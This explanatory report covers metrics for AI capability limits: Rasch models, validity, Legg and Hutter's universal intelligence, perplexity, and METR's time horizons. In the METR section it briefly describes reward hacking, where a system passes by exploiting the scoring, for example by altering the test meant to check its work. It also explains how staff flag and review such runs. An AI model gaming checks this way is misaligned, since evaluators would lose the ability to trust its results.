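# Measuring the limits of AI systems across tasks: unified metrics and their validity

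## What is a capability boundary, and what would make a measure of it valid?

A capability boundary is the set of task conditions at which an AI system's chance of success falls to a stated level, such as 50%. If a program almost always multiplies three-digit numbers correctly but almost never does so with nine-digit numbers, its boundary is somewhere in between. Developers, buyers and governments look for these boundaries because they often have to decide what work to give a system before anyone has seen it do that work.

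Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The usual result is a percentage correct. Percentages from different benchmarks share no common scale, and they are of little use once the best systems score close to 100%. Researchers have therefore looked for measures that cover many tasks at once. The time horizon expresses the boundary as a length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, merges results from many benchmarks into one score. Some researchers instead draw up a profile of separate abilities. Others measure action efficiency, which compares the number of moves a system and a human need to solve an unfamiliar environment. These measures rest on different ideas of what the limit is.

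### Tasks, success and difficulty

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) treats a task as a family of instances. If the task is finding a way through a maze, each instance is a particular maze with its own size, walls and goal. The task distribution describes how often each kind of instance occurs, for example many small mazes and few large ones. A system's success probability on an instance is the share of attempts that would succeed if it tried many times. Success is treated as a probability because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

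Difficulty is harder to define. It may be the number of reasoning steps, the size of a calculation, or the time a person needs. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) bases it on the resources needed to solve the task, and plots expected success against it. The shape of that curve matters as well as its average height. One system may be near-perfect up to a certain difficulty and fail at almost everything harder, while another with the same average fails occasionally at every level.

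Any such curve assumes that tasks rated as harder are harder for the system under test. Burden raises the case of a chess program that beats the world champion but loses to an amateur. A milder version of the problem appears in real data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) estimated question difficulties from the results of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Those estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels, according to NIST's *New Report* of February 2026. It is unclear from the data whether people and models find different questions hard or the writers' labels were poor.

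### Three meanings of "boundary"

In its simplest sense, a capability boundary is a threshold on one scale of difficulty. *Unlocking the Capabilities of Thought* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2024) defines a "reasoning boundary" as the greatest difficulty at which a model's accuracy reaches a chosen level. In its multiplication tests, GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, stayed above 90% accuracy for products up to about 220,000 and fell below 10% for products above 2 million. Accuracy therefore declined over a range whose upper end was roughly ten times its lower end, and researchers must choose where in that range to set the boundary. *RBF++* (2025) also uses a chosen threshold.

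The boundary also depends on the model's harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and instructions, so a stated boundary describes the model and harness together. Chen and colleagues treat a model with a calculating tool as having an infinite calculation limit, which leaves planning as its only constraint. On their own set of arithmetic word problems, tool use raised accuracy from 57% to about 72%.

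Many tasks make several demands at once, and for these the boundary is the edge of a region in a space with one axis per demand. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, compare knowing this boundary to knowing an athlete's high-jump limit. If we know that an athlete can clear two metres, we can predict failure at three, but we can't predict it from an 85% success rate without also knowing how high the bar was. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) likewise argues that a capability score must take account of what the tasks require. Naming the axes of a radar chart after abilities therefore does not turn benchmark percentages into measures of capability.

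For each ability, Prunty and colleagues subtract the task's demand from the system's level and call the result a margin. If a task demands 2 units of memory and 2 of planning, and a system has 4 and 1, the margins are +2 and −1. If strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other, the chance of success depends on the average margin of +0.5, and in the simplest version of their model it is about 62%. If the weakest ability is a bottleneck, the chance depends on the margin of −1 and drops to about 27%. With averaging, the boundary where the chance of success is 50% is a sloping line, along which tasks that demand more memory demand less planning. With a strict bottleneck, the boundary is the corner of a rectangle, and extra memory doesn't help with a task that needs too much planning.

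The remaining meaning of "capability boundary" concerns learning. Two systems may both learn to solve half of a new family of mazes, one after ten practice mazes and the other after a thousand. A test after training would rate them equal, but a measure of adaptation speed would separate them because it treats the amount of experience as one of the conditions that success depends on. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) lists learning and adaptation as a separate dimension from others such as autonomy and the pursuit of goals.

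Researchers on training methods use the term in another way. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a problem as inside the boundary if at least one of a large number of attempts succeeds. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly sorts tasks by whether the chance of success is practically zero or safely above it. A system that succeeds on 4% of attempts at a task falls far below a 50% threshold, yet it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts. Saying that a task lies "beyond the capability boundary" therefore means very little without the success level and the number of attempts.

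### The basic item response model

Whatever the meaning, the raw material is a table with systems as rows, tasks as columns and results in the cells. The Stanford AIMS Lab calls it the response matrix in its teaching material on AI measurement. To get from that table to a boundary, researchers often borrow item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties together. The simplest member, the Rasch or one-parameter logistic model, has a single equation:

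log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ

Here p is the probability of success, θ is the system's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds. When ability equals difficulty, the odds are even (p = 50%), so the 50% boundary is at δ = θ. The following example has two systems, A with ability 1 and B with ability 0, and three tasks.

| | Task X (difficulty −1) | Task Y (difficulty 0) | Task Z (difficulty 2) |
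|---|---|---|---|
| System A (ability 1) | 88% | 73% | 27% |
| System B (ability 0) | 73% | 50% | 12% |

A's odds of success are about 2.7 times B's on every task, because their abilities differ by one unit and e¹ is about 2.7. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty gives A an ability of 6 and B an ability of 5, and puts the tasks at 4, 5 and 7. Each difference θ − δ is unchanged, so all six percentages stay the same. No set of results could show which version is right, so the zero point is a convention and only differences along the scale are meaningful. An ability of zero does not mean no ability. Percentage comparisons of ability are also meaningless, since "A is 20% more capable than B" would be true in the second version but undefined in the first, where B's ability is 0.

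Requiring a higher success rate lowers the boundary by a fixed amount. A 90% success rate means odds of nine to one, or a log-odds of about 2.2, so A's 90% boundary is at difficulty −1.2, slightly below the easiest task in the table.

In practice, researchers work backward from successes and failures to find the abilities and difficulties that best account for them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests leading AI models, did this for 35 models on 15 benchmarks in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It chose the one-parameter model for its simplicity and strong predictive performance. On CAISI's published scale, 400 points represent a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task, so one unit in the table above would be about 174 points.

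The arbitrary zero does little harm within a single analysis, but it causes trouble when researchers compare separate ones. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (Zeileis, 2024) analyzes a mathematics exam that 729 students at the University of Innsbruck took in two groups, with partly different questions. To compare the groups, an analyst has to assume that one question, the anchor, was equally hard for both. Almost every other question seemed to differ in difficulty between the groups when the first question was the anchor, but only three clearly did when the tenth was. The second result is more believable because both groups' tenth question came from the same template, a system of three linear equations. Comparing AI systems' scores from separate analyses requires a similar anchor, a set of shared tasks or systems whose values the analysts can trust.

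The model also makes the stronger assumptions that each system has one ability and that each task has one difficulty that holds for every system. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often look unlike the human test data for which statisticians developed the standard estimation methods.

The table also shows why a percentage means little without a task distribution. On an even mix of the three tasks, A would score 63%. On a mix with 80% of X and 10% each of Y and Z, B would score 65%. The weaker system gets the higher score because its test was easier. Their abilities are still zero for B and one for A, and this stability is Burden's main reason for preferring estimates of capability to raw performance. To make such estimates, however, the evaluator needs a sound account of how difficulty relates to success.

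### Kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the property it is supposed to capture. A metric derived from an equation can still lack it. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman give the example of evaluators who claim to have measured mathematical reasoning when they have measured accuracy at answering maths problems. A model that has memorised the problems can be accurate without much reasoning.

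Predictive validity is the degree to which a measure forecasts results that were not used to build it. Universities use admissions tests because they expect the scores to predict how well students will do on the course. If high scorers did no better than low scorers, the test would lack predictive validity, even if its questions looked sensible.

External validity is the extent to which a study's conclusions hold outside its original setting. Burden imagines giving a dog an intelligence test that is well founded for humans. The dog scores zero, largely because it cannot read, so the score shows very little about canine intelligence. A test designed for people may similarly overestimate or underestimate a language model's abilities. A test that works in the laboratory may also be a poor predictor of how the same system performs in practical use.

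A measure can be reliable, giving nearly the same result each time it is repeated, without being valid. Adults' shoe sizes are very reliable but worthless as a measure of their arithmetic. Benchmarks can have the same fault in a less obvious form. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark designed to measure social bias, gave a ranking closer to those from the reasoning benchmarks than to those from the other bias benchmarks. BBQ could rank the models the same way every time and still mostly measure reasoning.

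Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed about as closely as benchmarks for the same capability. This casts doubt on treating separate scores as measures of separate abilities. It doesn't prove that the individual tests are bad, since benchmark designers define terms like "reasoning" loosely and in different ways.

Different validity checks can also give different results. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asked whether benchmarks of paid professional work measure anything that general test-taking does not. These benchmarks did not form a separate dimension under a statistical rule fixed in advance. Yet with the best-fitting prediction methods, several dimensions predicted scores on them modestly better than one general score did. A claim of validity should therefore specify the test it is based on.

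### In and out of distribution

A task is out of distribution when it comes from a different population of tasks than the one used to fit a measure or train a system. The term has no meaning until that population is stated. For a system trained on mazes of up to ten squares a side, a maze of fifty squares a side is out of distribution, but the same maze may be in distribution if the population is all mazes that fit on a page. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) tests estimates of capability by how well they predict scores on "out-of-distribution" benchmarks. These were subtasks left out of the fitting but drawn from the same larger collection, BIG-Bench Hard, so a reader who took the whole collection as the population would call them in distribution.

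NIST makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is less certain because the test contains only a sample of that population. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the test even when the evidence is too weak to conclude that they differ across the population.

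Even a large set of test items can leave out part of the range that a claim covers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a good score is no evidence about the same problems with larger numbers. Prunty and colleagues found a similar gap in their own test battery of about 19,500 items. They rated each item's demand on each ability from 0 to 5, and after they merged the ratings into eight broad abilities, no item reached level 5 on any of them, so any claim about tasks that demanding would be an extrapolation.

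### An audit of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark developers address these questions. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, three from 2018 to 2024 and three from 2020 to 2024. A keyword search for papers about benchmarks and language models left 2,189. They checked GPT-4o mini, a small language model, against human judgements on 50 papers, then used it to screen the 2,189 for relevance, which left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

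One reviewer answered a standard set of questions about each paper, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its authors concluded. A second reviewer sorted the answers into fixed categories, and the first checked the result. The team repeated the review for 46 papers. Agreement was only moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, so small differences between the audit's percentages deserve little weight.

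Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers reviewed presented any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark, and even an argument that the design better reflected what users want could count as evidence. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared models. In the other 84%, readers can't tell from the paper's own analysis whether a two-point lead is more than luck. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas. At least some of the tasks in 27.0% of the papers came from data chosen for convenience, which makes it hard to say what population the score represents.

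A paper without evidence of validity may still describe a good benchmark, so the audit measures how well papers supported their claims, not how many of those claims were true. It covers only peer-reviewed conference papers up to 2024, so it excludes benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, including some influential ones.

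## Can one measure cover every possible task?

Any benchmark covers only the tasks its designers chose. One way to avoid an arbitrary choice is to include every task. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a definition of machine intelligence that does this in theory, by taking a weighted sum of a system's performance over every task that a computer could pose. The definition doesn't locate a capability boundary, because it sets no success level and specifies no set of conditions.

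### The definition

Legg and Hutter begin with an informal idea of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, including a person pressing buttons. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, sees the coins land, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. Almost any game or test fits this form, because the rewards define the goal. The score is:

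Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, described by the probability of each action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, described by the probability of each observation and reward given everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
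- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a chosen general-purpose computer, the reference machine.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a very short program can print it. A long random string almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

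*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains that the weights have to be unequal because nobody can take an evenly weighted average of infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter halve the weight for each additional bit of program length. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Giving simple environments more weight rewards agents that make the simple guess.

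Some of the resulting rankings are intuitive. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level, gets a very low score because chess is a single environment with a small weight. A crude program that tallies which actions have led to reward scores higher because it gains a little reward in almost every environment. The highest possible score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter are unsure where humans would rank, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling input from human senses.

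The formula doesn't account for computing power. It gives higher scores to agents that learn quickly, since they collect more reward, but it doesn't separate learning from what the agent knew at the start. François Chollet's later idea of skill-acquisition efficiency is meant to separate the two.

### A case with three environments

Suppose only three environments exist. In the first, pressing "left" always earns a reward. In the second, the agent has to alternate between left and right. The third is a small maze. The shortest programs that describe them are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. Real programs would be much longer, but only the differences in length affect the ranking.

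| | Always left | Alternate | Maze | Score with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

With the original weights, A scores 0.45 + 0.10 + 0.025, or about 0.58, and comes first. A different reference machine might have a built-in instruction for mazes but need a longer program for "always left". If the maze program is 1 bit long and the "always left" program is 3 bits long, B comes first by a wide margin, even though neither agent has changed.

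### Why nobody can compute the score

*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives the halting problem as the reason that universal intelligence is incomputable. Some programs never stop, and no general method can identify all of them. A search that runs candidate programs may therefore find shorter and shorter ones for an environment, but in general it can't establish that it has found the shortest. Universal intelligence is also a sum with infinitely many terms.

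Legg and Hutter accept this and argue that a definition does not have to be a practical test. They compare their definition to that of randomness. A sequence is random if it has no significant regularity of any kind, which nobody can check completely. If mathematicians defined randomness by a fixed list of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Fixed benchmarks carry the same risk, so the argument has some force, but a developer who wants to compare two systems still needs a number.

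One approach is to replace Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* suggests Levin's Kt complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a Kt complexity of 20 + 10 = 30 bits, so a search can rule out programs that run for too long. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe used related ideas in their 2010 proposal for an "anytime" test, which adjusts the complexity of the environments to the subject's performance. The examiner can stop the test at any time, but longer tests give better estimates. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes trials of prototypes on AI algorithms and people.

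*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) introduces the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), a test that generates environments by drawing random programs for one simple reference machine. If each bit is a coin toss, a particular 10-bit program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being drawn, and a particular 20-bit program about one in a million. Because the sampling already gives shorter programs more weight, the tester can take a plain average of the agent's rewards. The result is an estimate from a finite sample, for that one machine.

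Because the formula weights environments by complexity rather than difficulty, even a perfect estimate of the score would not show how hard a task can become before a system fails at it. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) points out that the simplest problems get a very high weight, and reports the recurring criticism that the formula uses this weighting in place of a real measure of difficulty. An environment with a 30-bit program, for example, has a weight of about one in a billion. Legg and Hutter chose complexity over difficulty deliberately, noting that a complex environment can be easy, for instance if it gives full reward whatever the agent does.

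### The choice of reference machine

Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it has a suitable translation program. Changing the reference machine therefore changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter say this limit gives some protection but acknowledge that the relative intelligence of agents can still change. In the example above, changes of at most two bits in program length were enough to reverse the ranking. With a 100-bit translation program, a weight could change by a factor of as much as 2^100, or about 10^30.

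*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the score can depend on the choice of reference machine. When AIXI is defined for one machine and scored using another, a suitable choice of the second machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable policy can likewise get a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. For example, one can design a machine whose shortest program describes an environment that rewards the agent highly as long as it presses left and never rewards it again after it does anything else. That environment dominates the sum, so the policy "always press left" scores near the maximum.

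This proves that bad machines exist. It doesn't show how much rankings would differ between machines that a sensible person might choose, and Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. A defender can therefore propose a rule for choosing the machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) follows Legg and Hutter's suggestion to use the one with the fewest internal states. Another option is to require that the machine be easy to imitate on some standard machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that someone then has to choose the standard. The remaining option is to give up on a unique score and report results for a named machine, as AIQ does. That seems the most honest option, though it means accepting that the measure depends on a human choice about which tasks matter most.

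### Finite test suites have the same problem

*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats universal intelligence as one of a family of measures. Each measure is a weighted sum of an agent's expected rewards across all environments, with non-negative weights. An ordinary benchmark average has the same form, with equal weights for a short list of tasks and zero weight for all others. Using a short list makes the sum computable, but researchers still have to choose the weights.

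Evaluators could try to avoid the question by discarding the scores and keeping only how the models rank on each task. *Inherent trade-offs between diversity and stability in multi-task benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) studies this approach using social choice theory, the mathematics of voting, with tasks as voters and models as candidates.

If model A beats model B on three tasks and loses to it on two, A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. Adding a third model, C, can reverse this order. If C does worse than B on every task but beats A on the two tasks A lost, A's average rank worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6. B then leads, although no result for A or B has changed.

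Other ways of combining rankings have faults of their own. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) describes Arrow's theorem, a central result of social choice theory, as forcing a choice among desirable properties of voting systems. Applied to benchmarks, the theorem concerns rules that turn any possible set of task rankings of three or more models into one overall ranking. No such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

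- If every task ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order those two models.
- No single task determines the overall ranking by itself.

Zhang and Hardt used the theorem to explain why benchmarks that combine rankings are sensitive to irrelevant models. They also measured existing benchmarks, including ones that average numerical scores, and found that the more the tasks disagreed about which models were better, the more sensitive the overall ranking was to trivial changes. They observed this pattern in the benchmarks they measured but did not prove it for all benchmarks.

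Arrow's theorem does not apply to averages of raw scores. When models are ranked by their average percentage, adding model C does not change the order of A and B. However, someone must decide how many points on a coding test are worth one point on a history test. The theorem also does not make every combined ranking useless. If all the tasks rank the models in the same order, combining them requires no trade-offs, but the extra tasks add little information about the ranking.

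### Predicting text instead of choosing tasks

The choice of reference machine matters less for prediction than for action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that for an idealised predictor of computable sequences, changing the machine alters the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. AIXI has no such guarantee because, unlike a prediction, an action can change what comes next, and a wrong one can cut the agent off from all later rewards.

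Researchers have long seen text prediction as a possible test of intelligence. Legg and Hutter discuss Mahoney's proposal to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, with a test of text compression. Compression can test prediction because a good predictor can be turned into a good compressor and vice versa. Legg and Hutter put the best programs of the time at about 1.5 bits per character of English and humans at about 1. They also raise the objection that a powerful compressor might not easily become a general-purpose AI.

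Language models make the idea practical because their initial training, or pretraining, consists largely of predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. To calculate a model's loss on a text, evaluators take the probability that it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

N is the number of tokens. If a model gives probabilities of 50% and 25% to two successive tokens, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2, or 1.04. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.8, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. The text must be held out of training, or a model could score well by memorising it.

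In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a metric for comparing developers' models and informing shared safety standards, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's main evaluation data and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Perplexity is a continuous measure and needs no list of tasks, but it doesn't directly show what a model can do, and a reader could not have predicted the new mathematics from these percentages alone.

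Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), published by the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain note that OpenAI's held-out data came from its own codebase. They fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

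Factors other than general ability could affect such a curve. Newer models may have trained on more code, which would help them predict code in particular. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text, because the models had trained on different datasets. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that scores vary with the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. It also reports the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though the post's author doubts this. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts that the break is real but attributes it to OpenAI failing to scale up pretraining for two years and then catching up.

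More importantly, loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also differ little in loss, despite being almost three years apart. Loss also doesn't reflect the benefit of letting a model reason at length before it answers. Techkoll reports that METR researchers suggest differences in how well models use extra output may explain why the 2026 break in loss does not appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or in METR's own index.

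Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this gap. For 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he measured the underlying base model's loss (its error in predicting text) on text written after all the models' training data. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and this loss, adjusted for differences between tokenizers. At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models as a group. The result was similar for code, web pages and a mixture, which weakens the worry about OpenAI's use of code. However, it rests on few models, and Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading closed ones.

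Ivanov also gives an extreme example of how loss can fail to reflect ability. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing it, so its loss is infinite on any text with a Z, but it could still be arbitrarily capable.

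## How is an AI system's time horizon measured?

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that METR predicts the system will complete half the time. The metric therefore defines the limit of a system's capability as a threshold on a single scale of difficulty.

### Choosing and timing the tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take a person between one minute and 30 hours. The last seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, and each counts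 as eight hours long. One 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

Each task has to be self-contained, with a result that software can score. It also has to be one coherent piece of work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

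METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. For the original paper, people made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, the researchers had no human timings, so they estimated the times themselves.

These professionals start each task unfamiliar with the project, so their times resemble those of a new hire or a freelancer. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small set of changes to METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

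When several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs 120, the geometric mean is √(30 × 120), or 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. The geometric mean gives less weight to unusually slow attempts. One of the paper's main authors estimates, in a note on its limitations (METR, 2026), that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher across the suite.

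Failed human attempts don't count towards a task's time. This matters because only 286 of the 558 human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. According to the note, people often failed for irrelevant reasons. But if someone works for six hours without success, that is some evidence that the task takes more than six hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

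### Running the systems

METR first tries each model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then tests the model on a separate, larger set. Kwa and colleagues ran each system about eight times per task. METR now does six runs, each with limits on time and on how much text the model can process.

Every run counts as a success or a failure. Some tasks produce a continuous score, and for these METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. On the RE-Bench problems, the pass mark is the average score people reached after seven to nine hours.

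The staff then look for reward hacking, getting a passing score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. For example, a program might alter the test meant to check its work. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people review the flagged runs before METR settles the scores. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

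### From results to a horizon

METR fits a logistic curve to each system's results. It can be written as:

log-odds(p) = a − b·log2(t)

The model is ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t, where p is the probability of success and t is the human time in minutes. The left side is the log-odds of success, the same quantity as in the Rasch model. Each system has its own fitted values of a and b. Every doubling of human time lowers the log-odds by b, so a larger b means a steeper curve. The log-odds are zero when p is 50%, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(a/b).

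Suppose that b is 0.6 and the 50% horizon is 120 minutes, which makes a about 4.14. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so its log-odds of success are 2 × 0.6, or 1.2, and the predicted success rate is about 77%. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, or log-odds of about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings below the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon is 120 / 2^2.31, or about 24 minutes.

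| Human time | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 86% | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

The fivefold gap between the two horizons is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The gap depends only on the slope, b. A system with the same two-hour 50% horizon but a b of 1 would have an 80% horizon of 46 minutes, and would be the better choice for short tasks that must be done correctly.

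The Rasch model estimates each task's difficulty from the test-takers' results, whereas METR sets it in advance from the time the task takes people. This gives the horizon a familiar unit, but it works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. In the original data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates. However, Fithian (2026) reports in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty for AI barely rises as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes.

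The 50% and 80% horizons are not independent measurements, because both come from the same fitted curve, which has only two parameters. If a new model does better than its predecessor on very long tasks and equally well on the rest, its curve is flatter, and its 80% horizon can be shorter even though it is no worse on any task.

The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about 36 seconds, but METR doesn't publish horizons at that level. In its note, METR estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no system could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

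Kwa and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in a horizon. They resampled their data 10,000 times, drawing first task families (groups of similar tasks), then tasks, then runs, and recalculated the horizon each time. The 95% interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these estimates.

Much of this uncertainty affects all the models alike, since a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon. If every estimate were twice as high as it should be, the time it takes for horizons to double would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any single estimate.

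### Common misreadings

People have often misinterpreted METR's chart because its measures are complex, according to MIT Technology Review coverage cited in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A five-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human. The most common mistake is to think it means an AI can work unattended for five hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go, while a person would revise it along the way.

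Although people work eight-hour days, an eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do everyone's job, or any particular share of jobs. Most jobs involve other people and results that software can't score, and an experienced employee knows things about the work that METR's contractors don't. The horizon is a point on a scale of difficulty for one kind of task. With the same method, METR reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, such as operating a program by looking at the screen.

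A time horizon also doesn't mean that a manager can safely hand over every shorter task. The system fails half of the tasks at its horizon, and some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. Failures are also spread unevenly across tasks of similar length. When GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

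### The trend from 2019 to early 2026

The main finding of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, announced in March 2025, was that horizons had doubled about every seven months for six years. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds. OpenAI's o3, which METR added a month after the announcement, had a horizon of about 110 minutes in the paper, an increase of nearly twelve doublings.

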